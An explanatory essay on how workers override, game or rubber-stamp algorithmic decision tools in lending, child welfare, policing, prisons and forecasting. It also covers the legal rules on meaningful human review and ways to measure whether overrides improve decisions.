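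This is strong evidence that many of the changes were not genuine corrections, but it doesn't show that all of them were false. Ratings can also become misleading without anyone entering a false figure. If an officer rechecks only rejected applications, and looks only for facts that help the applicant, the corrections may all be true and still make the applicant look safer than he is.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of the study, estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The loan officers were responding to sales pay, not to a count of their overrides, but their behaviour shows that banning overrides did not remove their discretion.

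Wisconsin caseworkers sometimes had a better justification for changing inputs than the loan officers did. One consultant described a child who has a severe mental health crisis around the holidays every year, and a foster parent then has to stop working to provide full-time care. The assessment covers only the past 30 days, so staff raise the scores in advance. A programme director at the agency rejected the word "gaming" and said staff have always had to interpret contradictory policies to make them work for families. Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", meaning extra labour to make a badly fitting system function.

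The payment to that foster family may well be right, but the record now describes symptoms the child did not have at the time, which may mislead the next therapist who reads it. An exceptional rate could have covered the cost without changing the scores. Unlike correcting a mistyped income, which improves both the decision and the record, raising this child's scores improved the decision but made the record less accurate. Because the decision improved, there is good reason not to punish the caseworkers, but there is also good reason to make exceptional rates easier to request openly, so that caseworkers don't need to change the scores.

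### When a supervisor reviews the inputs

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks between 2006 and 2013. For each client, a loan officer answered seven questions about matters such as the quality of the management and the outlook for the industry. Software combined the answers with financial data to calculate a rating from 1 (riskiest) to 8. The loan officer could then override this rating by filing a report with reasons, which could be as vague as "bank-specific reasons". A second person often checked the loan officer's work.

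About 77% of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay and promotion did not depend on lending more. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they needed this approval. Credit officers expected this and partly reversed it. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest to observe, which credit officers were least likely to correct. Overall, the approval step did not make the ratings more informative.

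Three of the banks required approval for more than 90% of ratings and two for almost none, so other differences between the banks could explain part of the result. Only one bank had a substantial number of ratings both with and without required approval. Still, the experienced loan officers behaved as one would expect if review makes some ways of influencing a rating harder than others. If an organisation checks overrides closely but accepts the answers behind the recommendation without question, staff who disagree with the recommendation have a reason to change the answers instead.

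### Recording agreement and deciding by other means

A worker can also leave the inputs alone, accept the recommendation and act on her own view elsewhere. For example, a shop manager might accept a suggested order of 40 units and then place a separate emergency order for 20 more. The stock software would record full adherence. *Compliance for show* means that the record shows agreement with an algorithm but does not reflect how the worker reached the decision.

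The Wisconsin agency had to use a tool that rated each child's placement as "good", "fair" or "poor" and listed the obstacles to a permanent home. The tool was supposed to be central to the meetings about these children, but in 35 of the 40 meetings that Saxena and colleagues observed, the team filled it in towards the end because they had to. One supervisor let the consultants score it however they liked. The tool made no recommendation, so there was nothing to override, but anyone counting completed forms would have concluded that every team was using it.

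The tool used in Douglas County also had little influence on caseworkers, but they openly dismissed scores they thought were wrong. People who comply for show want others to believe they are using the tool.

Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021), in *Make way for the algorithms*, studied a sales organisation that introduced an algorithmic technology. People who thought the change undesirable pretended to go along with it while trying to avoid real change. Their pretence unintentionally led to the technology's full adoption, because shows of conformity encouraged shows of support for the technology, which encouraged more conformity. The sales department, which had relied on personal contact and a deep understanding of its customers, came to rely on a model's predictions from large datasets.

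The study did not count overrides, but it suggests a risk for employees who hide their disagreement. Managers who see high adherence and hear no complaints have good reason to extend the tool and cut back the work that staff were quietly relying on instead. A visible override might have given managers some evidence that the older way of working was still useful.

### Keeping cases away from the tool

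When a tool is voluntary, workers can avoid it altogether, which leaves no recommendation to override. According to Saxena and Guha, Allegheny County's tool was voluntary at first, and the county made it mandatory after staff used it too little. Even when a tool is mandatory, staff may be able to choose when to run it or which category a case belongs to. The Allegheny screeners who sorted reports before scoring them showed how easily this can happen, although they were not trying to hide disagreement.

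The sociologists Brayne and Christin studied predictive algorithms in policing and criminal courts. They found that staff in both professions resented the algorithms because they feared losing skills and being watched more closely by managers. Staff resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring data. The researchers conclude that predictive technologies move discretion to "less visible—and therefore less accountable" parts of an organisation rather than replacing it.

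That conclusion fits the loan officers and the Wisconsin caseworkers too. But the evidence that staff deliberately steer cases away from an algorithm to avoid disagreeing with it is much weaker than the evidence that they change inputs. Foot-dragging may mean using a tool late, half-heartedly or not at all, and these affect an override rate differently.

### How each route changes the records

Suppose team B from the earlier example, which makes 90 corrective and 34 mistaken overrides per 1,000 recommendations, starts hiding half of each kind without changing its decisions. It still makes 94 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, but its recorded overrides fall from 124 to 62.

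| What team B does with 62 of its overrides | Recorded override rate | Wrong recommendations on record | Error in the stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records them openly | 12.4% | 150 of 1,000 | None |
| Changes the inputs until the software agrees | 6.2% | 122 of 1,000 | False details about 62 cases |
| Records agreement but acts on its own view | 6.2% | 150 of 1,000 | 62 decisions that nobody carried out |
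| Keeps the cases away from the software | 6.6% | 105 of 938 | 62 missing cases, most of which the software would have got wrong |

Changing inputs and keeping cases away from the software both make it look more accurate than it is. Changing inputs corrects 45 wrong recommendations and makes 17 right ones wrong, so an auditor who looked only at the final recommendations would find an error rate of 12.2% instead of 15%. A manager would then have two figures suggesting that the tool and the staff were both improving, when neither had changed.

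The errors can also affect any model later trained on these records. Suppose the bank's records show two borrowers with debts of €10,000, but one really owes €23,000. If that borrower defaults, a new model will overestimate the risk of lending to people who really owe €10,000 and underestimate how much debt matters. In Wisconsin, if a child whose needs were exaggerated on paper did well after therapy, the therapy would look more effective than it was.

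When staff record agreement but do something else, a new model trained on those records will link the outcome to the wrong decision. In the shop, it would learn that an order of 40 units was enough, although the shelves stayed full only because the manager ordered 60. A model that learns by imitating past decisions will partly be copying the old model's recommendations. And if staff keep doubtful cases away from the software, the new model will have few examples of the cases where improvement is most needed.

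The size of these effects depends on how many records staff alter and whether the alterations follow a pattern. A few random errors among 100,000 records would do little harm. But loan officers concentrated their changes on applicants near the cut-off, which is where a lender most needs accurate data.

### Goodhart's law and rewards for one task

*Goodhart's law*, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 in a discussion of British monetary policy, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. Here, the regularity is that staff who disagree with an algorithm more often also override it more often. This may hold well while nobody acts on the override rate, but once managers push the rate down, they can no longer assume that disagreement has fallen too.

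A measure can remain good under some pressure, especially if staff have no easy way to change the figure without changing their behaviour. In the illustration at the start of this section, the override rate is a good record of the worker's departures from the algorithm until the penalty for overriding outweighs the trouble of changing an input. A popular version of the law, which says that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, is therefore too strong.

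In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made a related argument about jobs with several tasks. If tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured tasks will draw effort away from the others. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward what it can measure.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a bank that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of their lending. The officers made 31% more loans and the loans were 15% larger, but default rates rose by 28%.

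A worker whose tool recommends decisions still has to study each case, enter accurate information, report software faults and decide well. If managers reward only a low override rate, she has less reason to do any of this carefully. She could stop reading the files and accept every recommendation. Her override rate of zero would then accurately measure how often she disagreed, but the organisation would lose her judgment. Alternatively, she could keep studying every case and change the inputs whenever she disagreed. She would still catch the software's mistakes, but her override rate would again be zero and would no longer show how often she disagreed.

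Managers at the Wisconsin agency knew about this problem when they introduced their own tool, which scores a family's progress in seven areas. They refused to combine the scores into a single index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number.

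## Low override rates as a sign of empty human review

Managers who want staff to follow an algorithm welcome a low override rate, but critics of automated decisions are more likely to see a rate near zero as a sign that people approve whatever the software proposes.

When an organisation adds a person to rubber-stamp the output of an otherwise automated system, rules written for fully automated decisions no longer apply. The researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay on workplace law. The technology vendor iCentric treats a zero override rate over many months as a warning sign.

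### The argument and its premises

The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who really reviews recommendations sometimes disagrees with them.
2. This reviewer almost never disagrees.
3. So this reviewer is not really reviewing them.

An organisation can check the second premise by counting overrides, as long as staff record their disagreements. The first premise is harder to check, because it depends on how many recommendations are wrong and how many of those a competent person could recognise. The table shows the chance that a real reviewer would make no overrides.

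| How often a real reviewer would override | No overrides in 100 cases | In 500 cases | In 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 0.6% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1% of cases | 37% | 0.7% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.2% of cases | 82% | 37% | 14% |

Suppose an auditor initially thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be reviewing each case or approving everything. If someone reviewing each case would override 5% of recommendations, 100 cases without an override raise the probability that this reviewer approves everything to over 99%. If that override rate would be only 0.2%, the same record raises the probability to 55%.

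When the software is almost always right, a low override rate does not show that human review is empty. If the software errs once in 500 cases, a reviewer who catches every error and raises no false alarms has an override rate of 0.2%. Her work may still be worth paying for if that one error is a dangerous dose of a drug. But an organisation that explains its low override rate this way needs separate evidence that the software is accurate, because its staff may be agreeing without checking.

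Reviewers may also rarely override an algorithm because they lack the time or information to check its decisions. Someone who has to review 100 job applications in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and someone who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with. The review is empty in these cases, but the fault lies in how the organisation set up the job, and a more conscientious reviewer would do little better.

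A reviewer who fears the consequences of disagreeing may notice many of an algorithm's errors and approve its recommendations anyway, as some supervisors in Allegheny County did. The person affected gets the same result as if nobody had reviewed the case. Telling such a reviewer to be more careful would not help, because she had already noticed the errors she approved.

Another explanation critics often have in mind is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. Reviewers with plenty of time and nothing to fear can still do this, especially after a long run of correct recommendations. Reviewers who are rushed, afraid or prone to automation bias could all have the same override rate, but each group would need a different remedy.

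### Police officers and VioGén

Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An officer enters the woman's answers to a set of questions, and the software rates her risk of further abuse on a scale that runs up to "extreme". The police then choose protection measures that match the rating. These range from occasional discreet checks to guarding her home, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020).

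Officers can overrule the rating and are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it, but officials said officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so the officials may have been repeating a ten-year-old number.

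Eticas, which audits algorithms, concluded from the 95% figure that the decision "is being left to an algorithm" (*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*). Its audit, extracts of which appear in the AI Incident Database, also reports that officers raise the risk rating in only 5% of cases, and in fewer when they feel overworked. The drop is more informative than the rate itself, because the software does not become more accurate when officers are busy. It suggests that some officers accept ratings because they lack time.

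The audit relies on little data. The Interior Ministry refused Eticas access to the system's records. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, ministry sources replied that the audit lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had made more than five million risk assessments since 2007.

If the 5% figure held for all five million assessments, officers raised about 250,000 ratings, which suggests that they did at least some review. Officers may also have differed widely in how often they raised ratings. If a quarter of them raised 20% of their ratings and the rest never raised any, the overall rate could still be 5%. Eticas called the oversight inconsistent as well as minimal, and warned that without clear instructions on when to step in, a woman's rating may depend on which officer takes her case.

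VioGén's accuracy does not seem to explain why officers agree with it so often. According to The Star, about 14% of the women it rated as low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those it rated as negligible risk. That is 140 of every 1,000 women rated low. If officers raised 50 of those 1,000 ratings (5%), and all 50 women were among the 140, they would still have missed the other 90.

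That calculation is too strict because it counts every case of further harm as a mistake that an officer could have caught. A woman with a 14% risk may be correctly rated as low risk if others face far more, and her answers may not have distinguished her from the 86% who reported no further harm. Judges reviewed the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and found that it had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. The software therefore missed some women in great danger, but a more attentive officer might not have known which ones.

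All these figures describe the older system. Spain announced a major overhaul in January 2025, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports.

### Prison staff and RisCanvi

Prisons in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend, break the terms of a temporary release or become violent in prison. Psychologists, social workers and other professionals interview inmates every six months and enter their assessments, and the software returns a risk level of low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" then decide whether to agree with that level. A senior official told AlgorithmWatch that they agree with the software "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

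A 2014 official report gives some idea of RisCanvi's accuracy. The tool had rated 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of its warnings were false. Together these figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended, which gives the following breakdown per 1,000 inmates.

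| Rating | Inmates | Reoffended | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 467 | 84 | 18% |
| Low risk | 533 | 25 | 5% |

A careful validator could agree with almost every RisCanvi rating, because confirming a "medium" rating means judging only that the inmate is riskier than average, which was true of the group as a whole. If a medium or high rating is instead read as a prediction that the inmate will reoffend, RisCanvi was wrong about 408 of the 1,000 inmates, and validators who agree 95% of the time are letting most of its mistakes through.

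The 95% figure also leaves out two places where human judgment could matter. Professionals assess up to 43 risk factors before the software calculates a rating, so the rating already reflects some of their views. The validators' agreement also covers only the level of risk, and the official said that a low rating does not guarantee release and a high one does not prevent it. Measuring the software's influence on release would require knowing how often prisons release high-risk inmates and hold low-risk ones.

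### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, staff conducted a computer-based interview and the software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. The total determined a person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. About 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

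Disagreeing was harder in Poland than in Spain, because the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. Many staff would have had reason to try. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. A low override rate in such an office would still be evidence that software was making the decisions, but not that the clerks were content to let it, because the rate would reflect the rules at least as much as the clerks' views.

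### What European law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to such decisions. An organisation can avoid the restriction by having a person take part in the decision, so whether it applies depends on what counts as taking part.

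The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out the main requirements in 2019, drawing on its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board. The ICO said reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation and need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

The ICO said organisations should look into reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It did not treat frequent agreement alone as proof of empty review. This is a better test than the three-step argument because a reviewer of very accurate software can pass it by showing that she assessed the output.

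In the same advice, the ICO said that reviewers must not fear a penalty for overriding. An employer that punishes overrides may therefore have a legal problem as well as a practical one. If staff have the authority to disagree but are afraid to use it, a court or regulator could conclude that the software alone is deciding. The ICO's advice gives some support to that conclusion, though it is not a ruling on any particular employer.

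On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules, Articles 22A to 22D, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now automate more decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a right to have a person review the decision. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this definition to hiring. Most of the employers it examined believed their managers made the decisions, but the evidence suggested the software often did. In its case study, software rates candidates as red, amber or green. The manager can see every score and answer, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

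An overall override rate could easily hide a lack of review for some candidates. Suppose the software rates 40 candidates green and 60 red. The manager reads the green applications carefully and turns down 10 of them, then rejects all 60 red candidates at a glance. Her override rate is 10%, which may look acceptable, but most of the applicants have had no meaningful review. The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate. Where that is missing, it expects the safeguards for automated decisions to apply.

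In its audit toolkit, *Human review*, the ICO also recommends logging what reviewers decide, including their overrides and the considerations behind the final decision. Its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to record how a person reviewed each automated decision that someone has challenged. It adds that the system may be faulty if reviewers regularly change those decisions. An organisation could therefore face questions about its software when overrides are frequent, as well as about its staff when they are rare.

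The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a binding code of practice is not due before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, the ICO still described the guidance as forthcoming.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. A screen with a large "accept" button and a tiny override link would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support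 to do it. Neither article sets a minimum override rate. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

### Corroboration in California

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely "primarily" on one, they must direct a person to "corroborate" the decision. They may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

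Under the signed text of SB 947, the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that the software used (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). She may instead use other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, but the law does not require it. An earlier version would have required an "independent investigation" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026).

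Suppose a warehouse system recommends a warning because an employee's scanner was idle for 40 minutes. A reviewer who checks only the scanner log will find the 40 idle minutes and can confirm the recommendation. Another who asks the employee may learn that the scanner was broken. The first review arguably meets the law's wording, but it could not have uncovered the mistake. A reviewer who checks the software only against its own data will have a low override rate, however carefully she works.

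SB 947 also bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law, complain about a violation or help to enforce it. The ban does not mention reviewers. A reviewer who loses her job for refusing to corroborate an output might argue that she was helping to enforce the law, but the text is unclear on whether that would count. The ICO's advice directly addresses reviewers' fear of being punished for such a refusal.

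### Overriding for the sake of the figure

If a low override rate counts as evidence of empty review, organisations have a reason to make sure theirs is not too low. Under SB 947, for example, once someone shows in a legal dispute over a dismissal that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the law's requirements. A record of managers rejecting the software's output would help the employer make that case, whether or not they had good reasons.

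A manager might go further and set a minimum override rate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer overrides 6 of these and mistakenly overrides 4 correct ones, so her rate is 1%. A careless colleague approves everything. The manager then requires a rate of at least 3%, and both reviewers reach it by overriding additional cases at random.

| Reviewer | Overrides per 1,000 | Wrong decisions left |
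|---|---|---|
| Careful, no minimum | 10 | 8 |
| Careless, no minimum | 0 | 10 |
| Careful, minimum of 3% | 30 | About 28 |
| Careless, minimum of 3% | 30 | About 39 |

The minimum makes both reviewers' decisions much worse, because nearly all the extra overrides reject correct recommendations. It also gives them the same override rate, so the organisation can no longer use that rate to tell who reads the files.

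Real reviewers would probably choose their extra overrides more carefully. A shop manager could change an order from 40 units to 41, and an insurance clerk could reject the software's advice on claims worth very little. These overrides would do almost no harm, but the override rate the organisation showed a regulator would come largely from trivial cases, and staff might still approve every important recommendation.

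Some indirect evidence suggests that people would override for show if they had to meet a minimum override rate. Almog's Upwork freelancers made extra, poorly chosen overrides when an evaluator could see their reliance on the AI, and the European bank's loan officers altered inputs to get past a cut-off. Neither group faced a minimum override rate, so these studies make the behaviour plausible but don't measure how common it would be.

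Staff could also face pressure both to override the tool and to agree with it. Allegheny County cited overrides as proof that supervisors were free to decide for themselves, but also wanted them to agree with the tool more often. A supervisor who wanted to satisfy both wishes would aim for a moderate override rate, and would have to consider that rate as well as the child in the report.

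## Ways to monitor overrides without discouraging good ones

A supervisor who aims for a moderate override rate gets no credit for being right, because the rate measures only how often the algorithm is overridden. An organisation can give that credit by measuring how overrides affect the quality of decisions. It can also check the decisions where staff agreed with the algorithm, change when staff see a recommendation, or limit who sees the records. These methods all take more resources than counting overrides, and the evidence for them is uneven.

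### Forecast value added

*Forecast value added* is the change in accuracy from one step in making a forecast, such as a manager's override. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) explains how to calculate it. Gilliland worked for SAS, which sells forecasting software. Suppose an algorithm forecasts demand of 90 units for a product, and actual demand is 100. The table shows the forecast value that different overrides would have added.

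| Manager's forecast | Error | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (no override) | 10 | 0 |
| 96 | 4 | +6 |
| 106 | 6 | +4 |
| 112 | 12 | −2 |
| 85 | 15 | −5 |

An override rate counts the last four forecasts as the same thing.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, divide the manager's adjustment by the algorithm's error. If the algorithm forecasts 90, the manager changes this to 96 and the actual figure is 100, the ratio is 6/10, or 0.6. A ratio between 0 and 2 means the override helped, and they call anything below −1 or above 3 a "big loss". The ratio shows whether a manager moves forecasts in the right direction, but it exaggerates small mistakes when the algorithm was nearly right. If the algorithm forecasts 99 and the manager 103 for the same actual figure, the ratio is 4, a "big loss",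 although the manager's forecast is only three units off.

Gilliland's method also scores the algorithm. It starts with a naive forecast, for example that next month's sales will equal this month's. In his illustration, the naive forecasts are wrong by 50% on average, the software's by 40% and the managers' final ones by 42%. The software adds 10 percentage points of accuracy and the managers take away 2. Doherty (2024) explains that when several people adjust a forecast in turn, the analysis can score each round separately, up to approval by senior executives.

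For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent score is the number of corrective overrides minus the number of mistaken ones. Per 1,000 recommendations, team A from the earlier example scores −8 and team B scores +56. The teams are equally skilled, so the gap comes from their software. Value added can help an organisation decide where staff should be free to override, but it is a poor basis for ranking staff.

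Scoring workers on how much they improve on the algorithm also gives cautious staff a reason to agree with it. Following the algorithm always scores zero, while an override might score more or less, so a worker who dislikes risk may follow the algorithm even when an override would probably help. Scoring the accuracy of her final decisions removes that safe option, because following a wrong recommendation then lowers her score too. On average, the two scores reward the same choices, because they differ only by the algorithm's own error, which she should be unable to affect.

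Staff can sometimes alter the algorithm's inputs, which lets them spoil its forecast and then earn credit for correcting it. The organisation therefore has to store the automatic forecast before anyone changes it, along with the final forecast and the actual result. Gilliland's method needs 5,200 such records a year for 100 products with weekly forecasts.

### Whether forecasters change their habits

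In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) followed the British subsidiary of an American drug maker, which kept no such records. When the study began in 2004, the company's managers spent roughly 80 working hours a month in forecasting meetings. Logistics staff first reworked the software's forecasts until they "looked right". Managers from several departments then adjusted many of them again to allow for what they knew about the market.

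Because the company had not kept the original forecasts, the researchers simulated them with similar software. The logistics staff's reworking had barely reduced the median error, from 14.8% for the simulated forecasts to 14.5%. The adjustments made in the meetings had a larger effect, but only 51.3% of them improved the forecast. By the researchers' main measure, downward adjustments reduced the error by about 20% and upward ones increased it by about 11%. A company with these figures could have kept the downward adjustments and questioned the upward ones.

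Product managers' habits of overriding forecasts lasted until head office replaced the forecasting system with one for all its regions. Overriding let managers gain prestige by showing how well they knew their markets, and push forecasts in directions that suited them. This persistence is evidence that such habits do not correct themselves. It doesn't show whether scoring would have changed the habits, since nobody at the company measured the value the overrides added.

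Legerstee and Franses (2011) come closer to a test in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (an SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product line). They studied 21 managers in 21 countries who adjusted sales forecasts for another large drug company. In September 2007 the managers attended a session at headquarters, where they learned how they had been adjusting forecasts, how accurate the results were and how the statistical model worked. The researchers compared the year before the session with the three months after it.

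The share of forecasts that managers raised fell from 57.1% to 53.6%, and their adjustments became smaller relative to the forecasts. The managers' errors exceeded the software's by an average of 1.8% of sales before the session and 0.2% afterwards. The override rate fell only from just over 99.7% to 98.4%, so tracking that rate alone would have missed most of these changes.

The statistics are too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the gain in accuracy was substantial. The change from 1.8% to 0.2% is not statistically significant, and a comparison in units sold falls just short of the usual threshold (*p* = 0.066). There was no comparison group, and the training could have had the same effect without the scores. Part of the managers' bonus already depended on accuracy, so they had a reason to improve before the session told them how.

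Reports from companies are more positive but harder to check. Gilliland writes that sales staff at the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic had been required to adjust every forecast. A manager instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer, and they made fewer frivolous changes, though Gilliland gives no figures.

An organisation can also let managers override forecasts and then correct the results for bias. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Statistically correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate. This approach uses some of what managers know without penalising them for disagreeing with the algorithm. But managers who learn that head office lowers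 their forecasts may start to inflate them, much as loan officers at the Swiss banks proposed higher ratings when a credit officer had to approve them.

### Bad luck and missing outcomes

Suppose 60% of a worker's overrides are corrective. Over 20 overrides, the chance that more turn out wrong than right is still about one in eight. Over 100, it is below 2%. A manager who scores results every month will therefore reprimand some workers who have good judgment but were unlucky. These reprimands are the penalty for wrong overrides from the earlier illustration, and they make staff override too little.

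Frequent scores can also lead staff to overreact to chance. Petropoulos and colleagues cite research in which forecasters mistook random variation in their latest error for a change in the market. Reporting scores over a long period, with a margin of error, reduces both problems, but a new employee may then wait a year for useful feedback.

When selective labels leave the outcome unobserved, more data will not help, so someone has to judge the decision itself. Even a retailer, which eventually learns what it sold, cannot tell from an empty shelf how much more customers would have bought.

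### Blind review of a random sample

In a blind review, a competent colleague decides a past case again from the same file, without seeing the algorithm's recommendation or the first worker's decision. The organisation then compares all three. Blinding matters because people judge the same decision more harshly when they know that software advised against it, as the American mock jurors did. If the sample includes cases where the worker agreed with the algorithm, the review can also find errors that an override count misses. Team B agrees with 876 of every 1,000 recommendations, and 60 of those 876 are wrong.

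If reviews can affect anyone's standing, overrides and agreements need the same chance of being reviewed. Checking 100 of each would give a good estimate of team B's performance, but because overrides are rarer, each one would be about seven times as likely as an agreement to be reviewed. Staff would soon learn that disagreeing with the algorithm attracts attention. An organisation that wants to review extra overrides for research can remove the names first.

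Reviewers also make mistakes. One who is wrong in 5% of cases will find 57 of team B's 60 wrong agreements, but will also object to about 41 of the 816 correct ones, so more than 40% of her objections would be wrong. Sending her objections to another blind reviewer with the same error rate would leave about 54 real errors and 2 false ones, provided the two reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes. The second review takes more time, and each review of a long child-protection file may take an hour.

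Reviewers can judge whether a decision was reasonable given the information available, even though they cannot know what would have happened to a family that nobody investigated. This standard is also fairer to workers whose decisions turned out badly through bad luck.

### Known errors in the workload

An employer could insert a few wrong recommendations and count how many of them staff override. Because the employer placed these errors, it already knows the right answers and can measure *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that staff catch, without waiting for outcomes. Airport security software does something similar when it adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag to see whether the screener notices.

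Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an automated aid, which six times gave an instruction that their instruments contradicted. These students knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none. The aid also failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for those without it.

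Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 compared with 84 for students without it. Their total score would not have shown how readily they followed a wrong instruction.

If an organisation plants errors in an algorithm's recommendations to test staff, someone must stop any missed errors before they cause harm, which is easier with a stock order than with a report about a child. The errors also have to resemble real ones. A recommendation to order a million umbrellas is too obvious to show whether a manager would catch a realistic mistake. Staff who expect planted errors may also reject more correct recommendations, so the organisation has to track mistaken overrides too. Results for individuals are imprecise, since someone who catches 60% of errors on average could easily catch between 10 and 14 in a test of 20.

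### Reasons for both choices

Requiring a written reason only for overrides works like the fixed penalty *k*. If workers must also give a reason for agreeing, *k* applies to both choices and their threshold returns to 1/2. The reasons for agreeing may also show which workers did not review the case, since someone who has not opened the file will struggle to cite details from it.

If each reason takes two minutes to write, explaining team B's 124 overrides would take workers about four hours per 1,000 recommendations, and explaining every decision would take 33 hours. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whether or not the worker overrides, would take just over three hours and add the same work to accepting and overriding.

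Collecting reasons is useful only if someone can read and sort them. Fildes and Goodwin cite a survey in which nearly 64% of company forecasters claimed to document why they adjusted forecasts. When researchers looked inside companies, many of the reasons were in unintelligible shorthand, and nobody had sorted any of them into searchable categories. The antibiotic trial required reasons for only one choice, so it does not show what would happen if either choice required a reason.

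### A first judgment before the recommendation

A worker can record her own decision before she sees the software's recommendation, then keep or change her decision. The record shows whether she agreed from the start or changed her mind after seeing the recommendation, which adherence alone does not show. Deciding first also makes it harder to approve cases without reading them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asks for a first decision. Together the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less.

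When staff must record a judgment before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, switching to it means changing their minds on record. Almog's freelancers were less willing to do this when an evaluator could see it, so an organisation that keeps such records should not show line managers individual switches. Staff in a hurry may also enter anything just to reach the recommendation. Comparing first judgments with blind reviews would show whether they do.

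### Showing recommendations only where they help

First judgments also show where staff need no help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, propose building an algorithm around the mistakes that people make without it. They cite a review in which people and algorithms together did better than either alone in only 16 of 53 articles.

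In one hiring model, an algorithm can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it or make no recommendation. A recommendation can only move a manager towards the recommended choice, so it makes a difference only if she would have decided otherwise and is willing to follow it. A recommendation is worth showing where she is likely to be wrong and the algorithm right.

Suppose managers working alone judge 90% of experienced applicants correctly and the algorithm 80%. For school-leavers, the figures are 70% and 85%. With 100 applicants of each kind, the managers alone get 160 right and the algorithm 165. If the algorithm gives no recommendation for experienced applicants and managers follow it for school-leavers, they get 175 right.

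McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea online with a hypothetical hiring task. Each participant made 25 decisions, and the researchers randomly varied which algorithm advised them. Participants did best with the algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were uncertain. With its advice, they did better than unaided participants and better than any of the algorithms alone.

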